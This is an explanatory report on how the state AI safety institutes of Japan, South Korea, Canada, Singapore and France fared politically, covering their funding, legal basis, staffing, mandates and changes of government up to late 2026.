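# How the AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea, Canada, Singapore and France fared politically

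## The five institutes and the changes of government they met

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that studies, measures and tests the risks of advanced AI, usually without power to regulate the companies that build it. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it will help someone write malicious code or how easily a user can get past its safeguards. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* describes a fairly typical role. The institute evaluates the risks of AI models and systems, researches ways to prevent or reduce them, and represents Korea among its counterparts abroad.

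Between February 2024 and January 2025, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France each set up an AI safety institute or gave the role to existing bodies. Most of these countries have since changed prime minister, president or responsible minister. By December 2026, there was enough evidence to examine whether each institute had kept its tasks, funding, staff and legal basis.

### Why governments created them

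The model for these institutes comes from the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, reports that the UK and the US both announced institutes there, and that eight large AI developers agreed to let the British institute check their products before launch. The agreement was voluntary, which proved a weakness, and a year later the British institute had run into trouble getting access to the models. The American institute had reached an understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic only in August 2024.

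Governments presented these institutes as a way to promote the use of AI as well as to make it safer. François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian innovation minister who launched his country's institute, told Hemmadi that users need to feel the technology is safe, and that trust would lead to adoption and adoption to productivity. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports a similar argument from the French economy ministry, that France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI in order to support its development and its use in medicine, education and industry. An institute justified this way is probably easier for a growth-minded successor government to keep than one whose founders spoke only of catastrophe.

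The summit calendar mattered too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, world leaders agreed to build a network of publicly backed institutes, according to CTV News' *Federal government launching research institute for AI safety*. On 22 May, during that summit, the Korean science minister Lee Jong-ho announced a Korean institute, according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI*, and Singapore named its own the same day. Canada launched its institute on 12 November, eight days before the network's first meeting in San Francisco. Korea's opened six days after that meeting ended, and France's followed eleven days before the leaders' summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. Governments may have founded institutes to have something to present at these meetings, a motive that can fade once a summit is over. The dates don't prove this, but the French government did say that its institute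 would let France "play a full role" in the network.

### The five at their founding

The host body in the table is the agency, ministry or university in which an institute sits and through which it gets its money.

| Institute | Founding date | Host body | Legal basis at founding | First money | Leader and minister |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | Prime minister's instruction | No sum at launch; ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | Fumio Kishida; Ken Saito |
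| Singapore: AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) | 22 May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Designation by a state agency | S$50 million, for the centre's launch in 2022 | Lawrence Wong; Josephine Teo |
| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision | C$50 million over five years | Justin Trudeau; François-Philippe Champagne |
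| South Korea: AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) | 27 November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Ministry decision | State funds through ETRI | Yoon Suk-yeol; Yoo Sang-im |
| France: national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA) | 31 January 2025 | None of its own; two government offices steer four existing bodies | Government decision, no legal personality | Support from the France 2030 investment plan | Emmanuel Macron, with François Bayrou as prime minister; Clara Chappaz |

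No law covered any of the five institutes when they opened. Korea's National Assembly passed one within a month, on 26 December 2024, when it approved the AI Basic Act, which covers the safety institute (South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, 2024). In Japan, the trade ministry's launch notice, METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), named a host, a director and a list of tasks but no budget. France gave its institute, INESIA, the least legal standing of the five. INESIA "does not have legal personality (no new entity is created)", according to a research director quoted in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an interview published by Inria, the French computer science institute.

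The money column also needs careful reading because its entries cover different kinds of funding. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) promises C$50 million to the new institute. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre received its sum for research on privacy and trustworthy technology in general. CIO World Asia's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) reported that funding two years before anyone called the centre a safety institute. LNE (2025), the French national testing laboratory and one of INESIA's four member bodies, mentions support for INESIA from France 2030, a general state investment plan.

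### Who left and who came in

Korea is the clear case of a change of party. President Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, declared martial law on 3 December 2024, six days after the institute's opening ceremony, described in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025. Lee Jae-myung of the opposition Democratic Party won the presidential election of 3 June 2025 and took office the next day. The political change was a little less sharp than it looks, because Lee's party already held the majority in the Assembly when it passed the AI Basic Act, and had voted for the Act, which gave the institute its legal footing.

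Japan changed prime ministers twice, but all three leaders came from the Liberal Democratic Party, which stayed in power throughout. Shigeru Ishiba succeeded Kishida on 1 October 2024, and Sanae Takaichi succeeded Ishiba on 21 October 2025. The party changed its junior coalition partner when Takaichi took over. She had been Kishida's minister for science and technology policy in February 2024, so the Cabinet Office secretariat that coordinated the institute's launch worked under her. She was still prime minister at the end of November 2026, when News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported on her push to loosen rules that hinder AI.

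Canada also kept its governing party. Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau on 14 March 2025 and led the Liberals to victory in the election of 28 April. The change of minister probably mattered more to the institute. Champagne moved to the finance ministry in March, and on 13 May Carney gave Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, the new post of minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. Solomon was still in the job in September 2026, when The Canadian Press, in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), reported that he was talking with foreign counterparts about a new international body to tackle AI safety. Those talks are not evidence either way about the national institute's budget.

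Lawrence Wong succeeded Lee Hsien Loong as Singapore's prime minister on 15 May 2024. One week later the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency for digital industry, designated the Digital Trust Centre as the national institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). Officials presumably prepared the plan under Lee, since a week would have left little time to develop it. Both men belong to the People's Action Party, which has governed since 1959. The minister also stayed the same. Josephine Teo announced the centre in June 2022, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), and four years later she opened an AI safety conference as digital minister (Indiplomacy, 2026). Singapore therefore can't show how an institute fares under new leadership. It is useful mainly as a comparison,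 because a change at the top did not cause whatever happened to its institute after May 2024.

France is harder to classify because its prime ministers changed often while Emmanuel Macron remained president. Gabriel Attal held office until September 2024 and Michel Barnier until that December, followed by François Bayrou, whose government launched INESIA. Sébastien Lecornu succeeded Bayrou on 9 September 2025, resigned within a month and returned four days later. *Budget, fin de vie, crises, tests antidrogue et ambitions* (Vignal, 2026), a review of Lecornu's first year, recalls this as a "false start". Bayrou and Lecornu belong to different parties, but both parties support Macron, so the leader changed within one camp. Lecornu still held office on 2 December 2026, when Linternaute's *Remaniement ministériel* (2026) reported that he was considering a reshuffle for early 2027. The digital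 portfolio has already passed from Clara Chappaz to Anne Le Hénanff. The presidential election in spring 2027, in which Macron cannot stand, may bring the first change in the president's party since INESIA was launched.

### What counts as surviving

An institute can keep its website and director and still lose most of its value, so it helps to follow its name, tasks, funding, staff and legal basis separately.

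An institute's name is the easiest thing to check and the least informative, except where a new name comes with new work. Its mandate is the set of tasks the government has formally asked it to do. These mandates were often loosely defined at the start, so an institute's work could change a lot without anyone breaking a promise. METI labelled J-AISI's responsibilities "provisional", and on the day of the Canadian launch a senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa was still working out which risks the institute would check for and whether it would try to assess systems before their release.

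Staff numbers mix different things. Japan's headcount, for instance, includes people who also hold posts at IPA or at the research institute Riken. The legal basis is the law, if there is one, that names the institute and its tasks. Without such a law, the cabinet or minister who created the institute can undo the decision, and so can their successors. With one, a hostile government has to go to parliament to abolish the institute, though the law does not require generous funding.

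Funding has to be divided most finely, into sums that are announced, voted and recurring. A minister or cabinet that announces a sum is stating an intention. Before the money is paid, the government may fall, budget negotiations may shrink the amount, or a successor may want it for something else. A voted sum is much better evidence of political support, because somebody has defended it against other claims and the legislature has passed it. A recurring sum is better still, because it sits in the regular budget and the government has to decide to stop it. But a voted sum may not recur. Japan has paid for much of its institute's work from supplementary budgets, which parliament votes during the year on top of the regular budget, with no promise that the money will return.

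The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers facing questions in Parliament, describes Canada's C$50 million as "announced in Budget 2024". Canadian departments need new spending authority from Parliament each year, so when Trudeau left, Parliament had not yet authorised spending for the later years of the five-year plan. In France, 24matins' *Budget 2027* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the parties had found no compromise on the following year's budget. Until they do, any figure for French AI evaluation in 2027 is only planned spending.

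### The example abroad

The five governments had modelled their institutes on two that then changed course. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of April 2026 for strengthening J-AISI, sets out what happened. On 14 February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and moved its work towards the use of AI in cyberattacks, chemical attacks and crime. On 3 June 2025 the US turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with an emphasis on competitiveness and national security, including tests of AI systems from adversary countries and searches for hidden backdoors in them. (The Canadian institute has the same acronym, which causes regular confusion.)

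Britain changed governing party in July 2024 and the US in January 2025. Each new government kept its country's institute but changed its name and emphasis. These two closest precedents suggest that a new governing party is more likely to redirect an institute than to close it. However, there are only two of them, and both institutes did work that defence and intelligence officials had their own reasons to want.

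The international network also dropped "safety" from its name. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI Japan's *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026), an overview from July 2026, lists ten members, including all five countries covered here, and notes that the UK now coordinates the group, which the US started. Continued membership suggests that an institute is still active, but it requires little, since a country can attend directors' meetings and joint workshops with a handful of staff.

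With "safety" no longer the common label, the Japanese Cabinet Office sorted the institutes into three types by how they work. In the first, that of the UK and the US, the government builds its own capacity to evaluate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so that their abilities do not take it by surprise. In the second, that of the EU, with France as the example, evaluation supports the enforcement of an AI law and market rules. In the third, that of Singapore, Canada and Korea, the institute relies on open-source tools and the research community and produces guidance that companies can put into practice. The office wanted Japan to borrow the best of all three: benchmarks that government and industry build together, an evaluation capacity inside the state, and technical help with any rules that prove necessary.

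This classification of methods is reasonable, if a bit convenient for an office that was arguing for a larger Japanese institute. But it is a poor guide to how politically safe each institute is, because the third type groups one that has a statute, one that has a five-year allocation and one that is a university centre with an additional title. A new government would need to take quite different steps to abolish each.

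## Japan: a prime minister's order and one-off money

J-AISI originated in an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023, and neither of his two successors withdrew it. Under Sanae Takaichi, the institute received a large sum from a supplementary budget and a much longer list of tasks, but its staff had hardly grown by March 2026.

### Two years of guides

J-AISI spent its first two years mainly writing guidance for companies. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists a guide to the aspects of safety that a company should evaluate, another on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and handbooks on data quality, AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. In September 2025 it also released an open-source tool for companies to test their own systems, then gathered about ten firms to suggest improvements.

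In its April 2026 plan, Japan's Cabinet Office wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, whereas institutes abroad had dedicated test facilities and examined frontier models before release. Japan's national research institutes know a good deal about AI safety, but J-AISI had not managed to direct their work and only used their results. For instance, the National Institute of Informatics made datasets for checking the output of Japanese language models, and J-AISI gave them to other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model gives out harmful information, which appears to be the one J-AISI counts among its own developments. J-AISI did no analysis of hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer users' opinions.

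The Cabinet Office blamed a shortage of people and money. J-AISI had 31 staff, including those who also held other posts, and ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget. The British institute had more than 200 people and had started with £100 million (about ¥20 billion). The Cabinet Office wanted to enlarge J-AISI, so it had a reason to describe it as weak. But METI, the trade ministry that oversees J-AISI's host, had made much the same complaint in January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a spending plan for the institute.

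J-AISI describes obstacles that a bigger budget would not remove. Limits on civil servants' pay make it hard to recruit in a field where skilled people are scarce. The institute also calls itself a "virtual organization" whose participating bodies follow different rules for handling information. Several layers of governance above it slow its decisions.

### The turn of December 2025

The effort to enlarge J-AISI was under way before Takaichi gave her order. Officials from the ministries concerned met informally to discuss the institute between May and July 2025, when Shigeru Ishiba was prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's early 2026 paper *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*. In November 2025 Takaichi's cabinet approved an economic package, and the supplementary budget that followed included ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute. By 12 December the government had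 also drafted its first Basic Plan for AI, which called for J-AISI's staff of roughly 30 to double "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

A week later, on 19 December, a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party issued an urgent recommendation, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025). It asked the government to spend the supplementary money properly and to raise the staff from 30 to 60 as soon as possible. It also asked every ministry to second people to J-AISI, with those that deal with digital policy sending several each, and said the institute should be free to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. The subcommittee wanted the Cabinet Office, which leads AI policy, to become a joint supervisor of J-AISI's work and, together with METI, to pay it a stable operating grant.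 Its larger ambition was for AI developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate frontier models before launch.

Takaichi went further on the same day. At a meeting of the AI Strategy Headquarters, which she chairs and which includes every minister, she told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the trade minister, to bring in people from all ministries, industry and universities. The aim was a staff of 200, on a par with Britain. She set no deadline. Four days later her cabinet adopted the Basic Plan, which still referred to about twice the current number.

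The target of 60 therefore had much more support than the target of 200, since the party, the cabinet's plan and the supplementary budget all backed it. That support may also last longer, because Japan changes prime ministers often and a target that the governing party's digital policy group argued for depends less on Takaichi than a number she gave at a meeting.

### What ¥8.8 billion buys

The new sum, ¥8.8 billion, is about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. J-AISI itself grew by less than that, because a good part of the money goes to other organisations. The sum comes to about ¥280 million for each of the 31 staff, far more than they could spend on their own work.

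The Cabinet Office's April plan set out how the money would be used. J-AISI would develop methods for checking what AI models produce in Japanese, along with guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology would work under contract on the safety of robots that operate alongside people. The money would also pay for studies on how to evaluate frontier models before release, as a step towards a dedicated test facility, but not yet for a routine testing service.

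The plan does not break down the ¥8.8 billion by use. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）*, an overview of AI spending in the supplementary budget, doesn't either, and shows J-AISI's strengthening only as an unspecified part of a ¥34.1 billion item. The Cabinet Office transferred the ¥8.8 billion to METI on 30 January 2026, for METI to pass on to IPA, J-AISI's host. Under METI's plan, which covers part of the work, IPA hires private companies to deliver one guide and one testing tool for agents, three datasets and one evaluation program. The plan also includes a scheme for certifying AI systems. All this should be finished by March 2027.

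This may well produce useful products, but the contract ends in March 2027 and won't cover salaries after that. J-AISI's survival depends more on whether it has recurring money.

There is little sign of regular funding for J-AISI. The Cabinet Office's *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, which summarises AI spending in the regular budget for fiscal 2026 (the year from April 2026), puts the total at ¥502.7 billion. Only ¥1.1 billion of that is for AI governance. The education ministry's research on transparent and reliable models takes about ¥800 million of the governance money and investigations under Japan's AI Act about ¥100 million, which leaves roughly ¥200 million for everything else. No line mentions J-AISI. The summary leaves out spending whose AI share is hard to separate, so some of J-AISI's running costs may come from METI's general grant to IPA.

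In August 2026, the Cabinet Office published its budget request for fiscal 2027, *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026). It asked for ¥449 million, up from ¥91 million, for investigations under the AI Act, the revision of that law, an AI summit in Japan and a stronger AI policy staff. It also proposed a new ¥100.9 billion programme to spread AI built for particular fields, whose shared groundwork includes safety evaluation of high-performance AI. J-AISI would be an obvious candidate for that evaluation work, but none of the AI items names it. Eight months earlier, the party had called for stable grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office, but the Cabinet Office's AI items did not include one. METI could still ask for money through its own budget.

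### Thirty people and a target of 200

Under a draft roadmap released with the April plan, J-AISI would grow to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and to 100 by fiscal 2028. Even if it meets those targets, it will then have half of the 200 staff Takaichi ordered more than two years earlier. The Cabinet Office did not explain how or when it would find the other 100.

Secondments were supposed to provide the quickest growth. From mid-February 2026 the government asked ministries to lend J-AISI 13 mid-ranking officials for one to two years, starting between April and July. Five would work on safety guidelines for fields such as health care, robotics and finance, three on security, and three on planning, accounts and personnel. One would handle relations with foreign institutes, and one a survey of how people use AI. If all 13 came and nobody left, J-AISI would have about 44 people and would still have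 to hire about 16 more to reach 60. IPA was changing its pay rules to make this hiring possible. The seconded officials can help spend a supplementary budget, but most will return to their ministries before the roadmap ends.

The most recent official headcount appears to be J-AISI's own from March 2026, which was about 30, including part-time staff. That is the same number as before the December order. The institute's staff figures therefore show no evidence of the enlargement yet, but it is too early to call this a failure because the first secondees were due only in April.

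Akiko Murakami has been J-AISI's executive director since 2024, under three prime ministers, and the institute still listed her in July 2026. She is also group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance company. Given the pay limits, someone with her experience may need an outside post to afford a public job. But her second role is somewhat at odds with the party's call for full-time staff on site and with the government's description of J-AISI as a neutral third party.

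In March the secretariat had six teams, including separate ones for frameworks, standards and the use of AI. Its July organisation chart shows only three: strategy and planning, evaluation and research, and security. The new chart may be incomplete, but it is consistent with a move from writing guidance towards testing.

### From guidance to testing

J-AISI's original tasks were to study safety evaluation and draft standards for it, consider how to carry out evaluations, and work with its counterparts abroad. Under the April plan, J-AISI keeps these tasks and is also to build a facility for evaluating AI as an outside party, which it would use to test whether people could turn frontier models to harmful ends. The roadmap lists deepfakes, copyright infringement and the making of chemical and biological weapons as subjects for these tests. J-AISI would later test agents and AI-controlled robots.

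In cybersecurity, J-AISI is to collect and assess reports of AI incidents, including cases abroad that existing reporting channels miss. It is to share them with the defence ministry and the national security and cybersecurity offices. It would also give technical support to government investigations under the AI Act and pass on information that could help keep high-risk products off the market. Some of this work requires staff with security clearances. The change resembles Britain's, except that Japan kept "safety" in the institute's name.

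J-AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, and for this the plan relies on companies that have signed memoranda with the institute. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed one on 29 October 2025, eight days after Takaichi took office. The two sides agreed to share information on evaluation methods, develop tools and benchmarks to measure models' abilities and risks, and exchange views on where the technology is heading. The memorandum, as the Cabinet Office summarises it, does not commit Anthropic to giving J-AISI access to unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive visited Takaichi the same day, and she thanked the company for working with J-AISI and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan.

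She combined safety with investment, as did the Cabinet Office when it restated J-AISI's purpose. The office said the institute should have the information and technology needed for trustworthy AI, and so make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Two of the institute's three missions concern the spread of AI products and the competitiveness of Japanese industry, while the third concerns threats to life, property and national security.

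J-AISI's purpose is closely tied to growth, which probably helps it politically but may also create a conflict. If its staff find that a popular model is dangerous, they will have to report this while working for an institute whose stated aim is to make AI easy to use. J-AISI has published too few findings about particular frontier models for anyone to judge how it would handle such a case.

### A place in law

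Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. A summary of the Act in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) lists the AI Strategy Headquarters, the Basic Plan, the duties of public bodies and companies, and the government's power to investigate and advise, but does not mention J-AISI.

The party's demand that the Cabinet Office become a joint supervisor of IPA would also require a change of law, as the Cabinet Office acknowledged in April. METI and the Digital Agency currently oversee IPA. The Cabinet Office planned to study the change by the end of spring, together with ways to give J-AISI stable funding. According to the prime minister's office, in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), Takaichi said in July that the government would review the AI Act and strengthen J-AISI so that the state could evaluate high-performance AI.

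A Cabinet Office working group took up the review on 28 October 2026. By then the AI portfolio had passed from Onoda to the digital minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, who kept to the same policy. On 10 November he said Japan would draw on J-AISI's knowledge when assessing risks with other countries, as the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The next day officials showed the group a first draft proposing a duty on AI companies to ensure safety, reports to the state, official recommendations, and binding orders with penalties. J-AISI's role was on the agenda but not in the draft.

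A week later, the outline of 18 November included a larger role for J-AISI as one of five matters for the law to cover, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The working group left open how much larger the role should be. The other four items would apply to providers of powerful AI that criminals could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, including foreign providers whose services have a certain number of users in Japan. Companies would face penalties only if they failed to report or disobeyed an order.

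These duties could matter as much to J-AISI as the item that mentions it by name. The government can ask companies for information under the present Act but cannot compel them to provide it, and the working group noted that some had refused to cooperate. J-AISI's technical help is of limited use in an investigation when the company withholds the facts. Compulsory reporting would ease that problem, though it would not by itself let J-AISI test a model before launch. Google urged the working group to avoid any pre-release duties. Anthropic's Japanese arm supported binding rules for frontier developers and asked that other countries accept a single evaluation of each model.

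On 27 November a government panel outlined the draft bill, which the government intends to finalise early and submit to parliament, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). If the bill passes with the fifth item intact, J-AISI will gain a legal basis like the one Korea's institute has had since its first months. The five items do not include joint supervision by the Cabinet Office or a regular grant, so J-AISI could have legal duties but still depend on supplementary budgets to carry them out.

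## Korea and Canada: a law and a fixed-term programme under new governments

J-AISI does not yet have a basis in law. Korea AISI got one within a month of opening, while the president who had founded it was losing office. The Canadian institute has five years of funding but no basis in law, and its minister is mainly interested in getting Canadians to use AI.

### What Korea's law promises

The AI Basic Act of December 2024 merged 19 bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. Under Article 12 as the Assembly passed it, the minister of science and ICT may operate an AI safety institute but does not have to. The institute's listed tasks are to define and analyse risks, to study safety policy, evaluation methods, technology and standards, to cooperate with other countries, and to help companies meet the safety duties in Article 32. The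 government may contribute to the institute's costs within the limits of the budget, but the article sets no minimum.

This is weaker protection than "a legal basis" suggests, because a hostile government could stop funding the institute without changing the article. Seungmin Helen Lee describes the provision more strongly in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an analysis for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. She writes that the Act "called for" the minister to establish, designate or operate the institute. But such a call does not guarantee action. Lee reports that the Act also provides for an AI Policy Center, which the government had still not set up in July 2026, a year and a half after the vote. Korea AISI had the advantage of already existing when the law passed.

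The Act took effect only on 22 January 2026, more than seven months after President Lee Jae-myung took office. During those months the institute still rested on a ministry decision made under Yoon, which the new government could have reversed without breaking any law in force, but did not. The Act has gone through two rounds of amendment, and the January 2026 version published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) keeps Article 12 under the heading "AI Safety Institute". The amendments added articles on subjects including AI research institutes and help with the cost of using AI products.

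One of the institute's tasks depends on how seriously companies take the rest of the law. Article 32 applies to "high-performance" systems, and the draft decree of September 2025 set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which only very large models reach. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the highest fine under the Act is 30 million won (about US$20,000), so a large developer has little financial reason to seek the institute's help quickly.

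### Korea AISI under President Lee

The new government kept the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, who has led it since its launch. He was still executive director in May 2026, when he spoke at an event described in KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026). He described the same approach under both presidents. At the launch he told reporters that the institute was not a regulator and would make sure that safety rules did not become obstacles for companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. In July 2026 he called it "not a regulator" but "a sherpa" guiding the way to safe AI, in a statement carried by Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). A government that wants rapid growth in AI has few reasons to replace the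 head of an institute that makes no trouble for industry.

Korea AISI's funding is much harder to trace. MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025) puts the national AI budget for 2026 at 9.9 trillion won, nearly three times the previous year's. The science ministry alone plans to spend about 9.4 trillion won on AI in 2027, according to Money Today's *'AI Budget Plan' Drafted by Government*. This money goes towards things like data centres, chips and a national AI service for the public. Neither article gives a separate figure for Korea AISI, so it is unclear whether the institute's budget has grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

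The institute gets its state funding through ETRI, which lists it among its laboratories and divisions. President Lee's government has restored the research budgets that Yoon cut and plans to raise them by a further 11.1% for 2027. Some of the extra money may have reached the institute, but ETRI has many laboratories and can also spend it elsewhere.

When the institute launched, The Asia Business Daily reported that it was short of people for international work and linked the shortage to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The institute still relies on ETRI for hiring, and Korea AISI's *AISI Career* sends applicants to ETRI's recruitment site. It is also unclear whether the shortage has eased, and this report has no Korean figures comparable to Japan's headcounts and staffing targets.

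The institute's work in spring 2026 included a good deal of explaining and forecasting. In March it released a Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the science, with added examples from Korean law and industry (Korea AISI, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). Kim told the May event that a Korean edition of the 2026 report would follow, with 26 Korean cases on topics such as misuse and hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact.

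Korea AISI also publishes a quarterly forecast. For the fourth issue, in May 2026, its staff mapped three months of news coverage as a network of linked terms. They measured how central each term was by the strength of its links, by how well connected the terms it was linked to were, and by how often it lay on the shortest path between two others. "Governance" came first on all three measures, while the leading terms in earlier issues ("risk", "United States" and "regulation") had each come first on only two. Experts then used the results to sketch how AI governance might develop. This is a reasonable way to find out what the press is discussing, but it can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

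The government's wider AI plans give the institute little prominence. President Lee wants Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The summary of Korea's AI action plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), sets out twelve strategic fields, including computing infrastructure, talent, regulatory reform, defence and culture, but none has safety in its title. Korea AISI seems to have survived the change of party partly because few people opposed it. There is less evidence that Lee wanted a stronger institute, as Takaichi did in Japan.

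### Canada's office with two research programmes

The institute has C$50 million over five years from the 2024 budget, or about C$10 million a year. If the five years began in fiscal 2024–25, the funding ends in March 2029, a few months before the next scheduled federal election.

Canada's institute is a small part of a large ministry. Its office in the innovation department handles policy and foreign relations, while outside bodies do the research, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a briefing note for the minister. One research programme runs through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which funds researchers to pursue questions they choose. In June 2025 it announced ten short, high-risk projects on subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy models. Two longer projects followed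 in November, one on fake evidence in the courts and one on AI models that work badly for speakers of minority dialects.

The National Research Council, the government's research agency, runs the other programme, which studies questions the government sets. It had started 13 projects by late 2025, including work on deepfake detection, the risks of autonomous agents, and model benchmarks. The institute also hosted a meeting of the international network in Vancouver and contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

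The institute has about C$10 million a year for 25 projects, so it can't have much to spend on each. But this arrangement probably makes the programme easier to keep, because Ottawa has signed agreements with CIFAR and the research council, and a minister who cancelled it would have to explain the decision to researchers across the country. They include those at the three AI institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, which the government is proud of. The drawback is that the institute itself still has little visibility.

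### A minister for adoption finds work for the institute

Evan Solomon seemed unlikely to defend AI safety when he became minister in May 2025. He called the speed of AI's growth a "crisis moment" for Canada, urged companies to adopt the technology and wanted regulation to be "light, tight, [and] right", according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. He also decided not to revive the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that stalled when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025.

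Two months into the job, however, Solomon backed a C$1 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund that had raised C$29 million for research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He said in the announcement (Government of Canada, 2025) that the partnership would help make AI systems "not only powerful but also reliable". The institute paid its share through CIFAR, as part of its existing programme, so the contribution does not show that its budget had grown. CIFAR also dates a C$1 million commitment to a "global AI safety initiative" to February 2026, which may well be the same money.

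Between February and April 2026, Solomon moved the institute up the list of aims he presented to Parliament. On 2 February he told the House of Commons science committee that his three aims were to build, empower and protect. He reached "protect", and with it the institute, only after the chair had asked him to wind up (Standing Committee on Science and Research, *Evidence*, 2026). He used the same order before the ethics committee three days later, but put "protect" first when he spoke to the Senate on 14 April.

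Meanwhile, the government had found an immediate use for the institute. A tragedy in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had raised questions about how OpenAI decides when to report a threatening user to the police. In the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Solomon told senators that he had summoned the company to Ottawa, found its answers disappointing and made five requests to its chief executive, Sam Altman. One was to let the institute closely examine OpenAI's safety protocols. The institute would report to Solomon, who would then decide what kind of regulation Canada needed.

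Solomon gave a similar answer when Senator Claude Carignan asked whether Canadian agencies would get access to Claude Mythos to test their own systems. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws in software, and the company had held it back from general release. Solomon had met Anthropic's leaders that morning and said the institute was involved in the talks, but he would not say whether Canada had secured access.

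The institute's job had changed since 2025, when its research partners studied deepfakes and dialects. It was now advising a minister on OpenAI's conduct, which made it more useful to him and harder to dispense with. But it still had no legal power to inspect anything, so it saw only what the company agreed to show.

### The second C$50 million

On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which promised C$50 million for the institute. The 2024 budget had included the same amount, so this could easily have been the old money announced again. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) noted that the strategy mixed new measures with previously announced ones. McLauchlan (2026), in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, reported the C$50 million without saying whether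 it was new.

The C$50 million in the new strategy is new money. *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada from the week of the launch, lists it as "an additional $50 million", separate from the C$50 million that created the institute. This brings the total promised to C$100 million.

The note does not give the period the second sum covers. The announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) describes a strategy for the next five years but sets no schedule for the institute, and Darpan Magazine (2026) found the whole document "light on timelines and details". If spread over five years starting now, the new money would double the institute's average budget to about C$20 million a year until the 2024 money ran out. If most of it came after 2029, the institute would last longer without growing much. Parliament still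 has to approve the spending.

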